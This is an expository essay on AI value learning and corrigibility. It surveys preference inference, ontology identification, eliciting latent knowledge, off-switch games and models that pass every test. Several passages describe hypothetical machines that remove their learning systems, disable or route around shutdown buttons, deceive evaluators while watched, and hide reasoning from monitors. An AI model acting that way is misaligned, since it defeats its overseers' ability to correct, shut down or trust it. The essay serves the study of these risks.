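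Any method that defines preferences over observations fails on this example. Inverse reinforcement learning can instead define reward over states of the world, as Merker and colleagues do, and "the friend is safe" could be a feature of those states. But the machine would still be learning from an operator who acts contentedly because of a false belief. To interpret that contentment correctly, it has to model what the operator believes as well as wants.

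Mistaken beliefs are only one way behaviour can depart from preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can never separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, and it turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A perverse planner, −p, does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so it produces the same policy from the opposite reward: (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

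For example, someone who always takes tea when offered tea or coffee might like tea and choose well, or might hate tea and always choose what they hate. Both explanations predict the same choice every time, so further observation can't distinguish them. The proof holds even if the machine knows the person's whole policy from the start.

A preference for short descriptions barely distinguishes the perverse account from a reasonable one, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols. Other bad accounts are shorter still. One gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do, which makes every action perfectly rational and every mistake intentional. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a reasonable account would have to be longer, because it must record details such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will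 pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They prove the result about R and −R for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

Asking questions does not get around the result, because an answer is also behaviour. "Yes, brains matter" is evidence that brains matter only if the operator tends to tell the truth. The machine needs some assumption like this that it did not learn by observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Merker and colleagues make one when they require every βᵢ to be zero or positive, which means their demonstrator may neglect the laptop but never deliberately goes against their own preferences by steering towards it.

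This may be less of a problem in practice. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that a designer could try to write down. But the result does count against one hope for the operator model, that a machine could get its rules for extracting preferences simply by predicting people better. Soares's "explicit rules" have to come from the designers, or from training that already treats some of what people say as true.

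### Values inferred from other values

Behaviour also gives incomplete evidence of what people value, because they care about many outcomes they never encounter. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the cousin or seen him with a scorpion. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as his health. He argues that a machine could make the same inference if its model recorded why people value things as well as how much.

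He proposes that the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference the person expects it to make to other outcomes they value. Suppose that catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated then raises her expected value from −20 to −5, so it is worth 15 to her. If she is already immune, it is worth nothing. A machine that sees her get vaccinated can also work backwards and infer that she wants to avoid flu, while a method that records only a reward for being vaccinated would miss this.

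De Font-Reaulx reports no experiments, but Soares's own example is a fair test of the method. If the operator model includes that people value happy feelings and believe feelings require a brain, the machine can infer that a brainless animatronic is worthless, even though nobody labelled one. If the model instead includes that people value smiling human-shaped things, the missing brain makes no difference, because the animatronic smiles just as well. The labels fit both values, and the method extends whichever one it starts with. It also can't work out what value something new has in itself.

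So it is a good answer to the problem of unseen outcomes, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, since it assumes people pursue their goals sensibly. It also doesn't settle the case of the friend in hiding, because the formula uses the person's own beliefs and the operator believes the report. De Font-Reaulx himself raises a similar difficulty with the example of a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should help him smoke. Soares thought a "do what I mean" design might be enough for concrete goals such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but not for goals like "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge".

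Almost all the progress here came from research on preference learning, which early readers complained Soares had overlooked. He cited Ng and Russell but gave their approach only one paragraph.

### Understanding and motivation

Language models offer another way to build the operator model. A current one can easily identify brains as more important to people than wind. This ability is new since 2015, and it makes the wind and elevation example much less persuasive.

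Matthew Barnett's larger claim in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* depends on a distinction between understanding what people value and making that knowledge available. A machine that understands might still lie or say nothing. GPT-4 answers openly, so Barnett thinks a successor could serve as an adequate "human value function", which designers could connect to another system. He cites Soares's revised sentence that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task" as evidence that MIRI had expected the extraction to be hard.

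Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied that Barnett had misread the sentence. He reads it as describing programmers who find the part of a machine's world model that represents human preferences and connect it to the machine's goals. The surrounding text supports him, since it goes on to discuss whether that connection would survive changes in the model. Bensinger also asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI about human values when they could already consult a human. One answer is that nobody can consult a human about thousands of possible questions before deciding which to ask. Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for this on a small scale.

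Soares told Barnett that answering ethical dilemmas as well as an ordinary person does not identify anything a superintelligence could safely optimise. He preferred to point the machine indirectly at the judgement of careful humans, and said value learning was not very hard if one could assume this would work.

In the 2015 paper, Soares treats learning values as an unsolved problem and understanding them as not enough. He connects these claims in the passage on the operator model, where he supposes that the machine may already have the information about what its operator wants and says the difficulty is "designing the system to use this information in exactly the right way". GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that this information is easier to obtain than the paper suggests, but much weaker evidence about how a more powerful machine would use it.

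MIRI's defenders give another reason to expect machines with accurate beliefs but the wrong preferences. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a machine with the wrong preferences can predict as well as any other. Critics answer that training can penalise bad behaviour just as directly. That is true, but Soares pointed out in 2015 that a machine which knows its operators disapprove of its preferences may pass every test, because passing is its only way out of the test environment. A year after his essay, Barnett put more weight on behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what users mean, rather than taking instructions to the literal extreme that older thought experiments had led people to expect.

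Soares now thinks most of the difficulty lies in motivation. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says the larger part of the alignment problem is "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than choosing what to point it at. He and Yudkowsky develop this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a system can end up with drives nobody chose, however well it understands what its makers wanted.

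Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. Their charge of unfalsifiability has some force here. If a machine with the wrong motives would behave well until it could no longer be stopped, its good behaviour today is only weak evidence against the theory. But for the same reason, good behaviour is also only weak evidence that the machine's motives are right.

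## Keeping the goal as the world model and the machine change

A machine could ask the right questions, get true answers and still lose what it had learned, because the labels attach to things in its world model and that model may change. Soares illustrates this with the goal of producing diamond, which is much simpler than human happiness. The programmers have an atomic model of physics, so they label each training outcome by how many of its carbon atoms have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. They inspect the machine's world model to see how it represents atoms, then hard-code a tool that identifies them.

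Then the machine works out nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon anywhere. The machine now counts zero diamond in every outcome it considers likely, even one full of diamonds. It still gives a tiny probability to worlds with hidden fundamental carbon atoms, and its actions affect the rating only in those worlds.

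Suppose the probability that nuclear physics is wrong is one in a million. One plan makes a thousand tonnes of diamond if nuclear physics is right and one tonne if it is wrong. Another devotes everything to searching for hidden atoms, and makes nothing if nuclear physics is right and two tonnes if it is wrong. The tool counts the thousand tonnes as zero, so the expected ratings are one millionth of a tonne for the first plan and two millionths for the second, and the machine chooses the second. A smaller probability would reduce both ratings by the same factor, so the machine would make the same choice.

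Ideally the machine would deduce that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms the programmers meant. The same problem, called ontology identification, arises when the machine models its operator. It might first represent the operator as a simple reward function and later as a fuzzy, changing object made of cells, which are made of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. Any rule for extracting the operator's preferences has to identify the operator in both representations.

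### Translating a goal or re-reading the labels

Soares credits the problem to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a paper from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. One could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the machine's observations, whose format stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this for much the same reason that Soares rejects reward signals.

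De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Each of his models has a finite set of hidden states. At every step the machine acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the machine gets an observation that depends on that state. The goal U assigns a number to each state of the old model. He looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution.

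To choose φ, de Blanc adds a return map from old states to new ones. The machine can then translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. With a good pair of maps, this gives nearly the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold for an old state translated into the new model and back, and translated states should produce the same observations as the originals. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

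He tried this on a machine that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right end is therefore still worth 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the third of the four squares, the same map would make the fourth of the five worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5. That is defensible, but it's hard to say whether the programmers meant it.

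De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it is impractical for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck in several local optima, and the published map is the best of ten runs.

Even a better algorithm for translating the old goal cannot supply a distinction that the goal lacks. Suppose the old model has a single state for a smiling person, and the new one distinguishes people from animatronics that look and behave exactly like them. Both new states match the old one equally well, so both inherit its value. The machine then has an inductive ambiguity and needs to ask.

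Soares suggests that the machine might go back to its sense data and infer what the operators labelled, using the methods it already has for inferring a world model. If they labelled a stone in front of a camera, the images come from a lattice of carbon atoms in the atomic model and from a lattice of six-proton nuclei in the nuclear model. The machine would move the label from the first lattice to the second. This has an advantage over translation because it could work even if the old model was badly wrong.

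However, the images have many causes, including the lens, the lighting and the operators' belief that the stone is a diamond, and the label could refer to any of them. Soares thinks a solution probably needs a better understanding of world models with several levels, since people mostly think about gems and not atoms. He describes his suggestion as promising but far from formal. It also requires labels that are tied to observations. If the programmers wrote their training outcomes directly in terms of atoms, the machine has no observations to reinterpret when its world model changes.

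### Finding the diamond in a neural network

Programmers can't hard-code an atom-finder for a neural network, because its internal state is a long list of numbers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described the resulting problem using another diamond, kept in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a sequence of actions. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so the video looks normal. The network may represent the theft internally, but the people watching see only the video.

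The obvious remedy is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond from the first network's internal state. People can supply correct answers only in cases they understand. A reporter that translates what the first network represents would fit all of those answers, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video deceives people, which is when a correct answer matters most. The report considers a series of training strategies and describes how each could fail. This is Soares's inductive ambiguity again, now in the reporter, which was supposed to find what the labels refer to.

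*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a way to get text from a network's internal state without training on human answers. The method starts with two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an internal state in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the state. It does not directly reward readable or faithful text, but the descriptions became more informative during training on all three models evaluated. Since the pair isn't trained to match human answers, there is less pressure on it to imitate human mistakes. The two copies could still, in principle, develop a code that misleads human readers.

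For a long time, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly sought a full account of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and that monitors that inspect a model's internal activity are more urgently needed than before. Turning that activity into text is progress on reading a world model that nobody designed. Soares's diamond-maker must also keep "diamond" linked to the right part of its world model through every change in that model, and keep using that link to rate outcomes as it searches for ones that score well.

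### Why a learner might stop learning

Even if ontology identification works and the labels keep their meaning, the machine may prefer to stop receiving them. Suppose it currently rates a world of smiling animatronics at 10 and a world of happy people at 4. It predicts that more labels would lower the animatronics' rating and lead it to choose the people. It can also remove its learning system. Keeping the system would lead to happy people, which it now rates at 4, while removing it would lead to animatronics, which it now rates at 10, so it removes the system.

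Programmers could try to lock that part of the code, but Soares doubts that anyone could trust the lock once the machine can model itself and consider modifying itself. He would prefer a machine that can remove its learning system but gives that action a low rating. In 2015 he knew of no complete proposal for such a machine.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) turns the worry into a formal no-go result for agents that simply maximise expected reward given their beliefs. It assumes that shutting down earns zero for ever and that a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The result depends mostly on these assumptions, much as the argument above depends on the 10 and the 4. It is useful to ask what sort of agent would not compare its options in this way.

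*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives conditions under which a value learner gains nothing by steering its own learning. In the paper's example, a machine gives equal probability to two theories of value, one that cakes are good and one that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which theory is right before it acts.

If the machine judges everything by its present half-and-half values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to one or the other with equal probability, for an average of 1. Causing the deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the machine doesn't ask. Armstrong therefore requires the machine to judge each future by the values it would hold in that future. If it learns that cakes are good, the cake counts as 1, and if it learns that deaths are good, the three deaths count as 3. Asking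 is then worth 2 on average, so the machine asks.

This is not enough if the machine can predict the answer. Suppose it knows the operators will say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant would leave its values evenly split and still give it 1.5, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would scheme to hear "cake". Armstrong's remedy is that no action may change the machine's *expected* probability that a theory of value is right. This resembles the rule in ordinary probability that someone who knows they will believe something tomorrow should believe it today. Under this remedy, a machine that is sure it will hear "cake" must already value cake, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

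Even this leaves a gap, because a statement can mix facts with values. Suppose the machine can make three of one thing and one of the other, will find out which before acting, and expects the operators to say that the good option is the harder one. That answer favours neither cakes nor deaths on average, but it lowers what the machine can achieve from 1.5 to 1, so the machine would rather not hear it. Armstrong's final condition closes the gap by applying the rule given any fact h as well:

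E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Here C(u) means that u is the correct theory of value, and a is any action.

In the animatronics example, this means that a machine that expects the labels to favour people must already favour people, so it has no reason to remove its learning system. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to design such a machine and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. The condition also doesn't improve the machine's theories of value.

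He knows how to build a cruder alternative, which compensates the machine for accepting a change of goal. When the goal changes from u to v, the machine's score becomes v, minus the v it expects to achieve, plus the u it would have expected if the change had failed. Suppose it expects 10 from the animatronics under its present goal, and 6 from happy people under the goal it would have after new labels. Its expected score after the change is 6 − 6 + 10 = 10, the same as without the change. The machine therefore has no reason to prevent the new labels, but it also has no reason to protect the equipment that delivers them, and might take that equipment apart for materials. Armstrong also notes that the machine would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

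### Does doubt make a machine accept correction?

A more popular idea is to make the machine uncertain about its goal and have it treat people as the authority on what that goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the robot watches someone who behaves as if alone.

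In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. To maximize the value of her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, but the robot might then conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers she values the two kinds about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

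Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the same idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that the act is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. An informed human would allow the act if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot keeps its off switch because that decision gives it information about its goal. The researchers prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the act is good or bad.

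Human error weakens the incentive to wait. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below one third. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the act is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if e is below about 2%. Sometimes people would want the robot to act without waiting. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly confident does the same calculation and has the same reason not to wait.

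Later versions need further assumptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds new incentives for the machine to disable the switch when it and the human each see only part of the situation. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a cooperative learner accepts shutdown under four conditions. Two of these are that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the machine knows what the human has observed.

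The objection that MIRI's side presses hardest, set out in the LessWrong wiki page *updated deference*, is that a machine that values the off switch as a source of information may prefer to get the information another way. In the example above, suppose the machine could study people for a month, find out whether the act is good, and act only if it is. It would get the same value of 8 that the human's veto provides. If the human errs 5% of the time, the veto is worth only 7.4, and study is better. Once the machine has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee that point, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded part of this in 2016. Their model makes the human the only source of information, and they noted that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn, and then decide.

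This matters mainly when the machine ends up with the wrong goal, which can happen if its prior (the probabilities it starts with) excludes the truth, a failure of realizability. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and interested in what people say. Once they tell it red, it has no more questions and makes red paperclips.

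*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have this effect. In its example, an act is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot calculates that the act is worth 2 or 54, so it goes ahead whatever the human orders. When θ is 1, the true result is −50. This happens in 5% of cases, for an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the robot has no incentive to obey it.

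Hard-coding obedience to the button helps. The human can order a safe act worth 1 and then shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the button if it can take a route around it. Carey also tries a simple form of Armstrong's compensation, which works when the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off but fails when it leaves the robot slightly better off.

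Russell, who worked on both cooperative games, replied to the objection in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks it misdescribes the proposal, because a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability. With a broad prior, the machine would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He argued that even if the prior slightly missed the true goal, a goal that delivered 99.9% of the possible value would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts. Some defenders would go further and say that a machine with a correct model of people should sometimes refuse to be switched off, as the car refuses the toddler.

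Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to state to settle far from human values. According to the blog, the crux is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected. Carey's example supports Yudkowsky here, because a single wrong sign is a small coding mistake that causes a very large error in the outcome. Russell's 99.9% measures the outcome, and nobody has shown how to make a prior broad enough to achieve it while keeping the calculations feasible.

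The two also disagreed about whether anyone could build the proposal. Modern systems get their abilities from training, and according to the blog, that process has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human goals. Russell objected that this applies only to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly.

### Passing every test

The machine that rates animatronics at 10 and people at 4 can score higher by favouring people while the operators are watching. It gets 4 if it reveals its preference and they correct it, but 10 if it passes every test and leaves the laboratory uncorrected. Soares warned of this in 2015 and added that a dimension of value missing from the training examples will probably be missing from the tests too. He wanted operators to be able to inspect a machine's world model and decision procedure for signs of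 deception, even if its goals appeared sound.

For a few years, developers could do some of this by reading the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Lindsey expects that to become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading internal activity can recover some of what the written reasoning leaves out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

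A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so an unspoken suspicion is not in itself evidence of deception. To find out whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, testers have to compare cases where the model has it with cases where it doesn't, and these are hard to tell apart if the model doesn't mention it.
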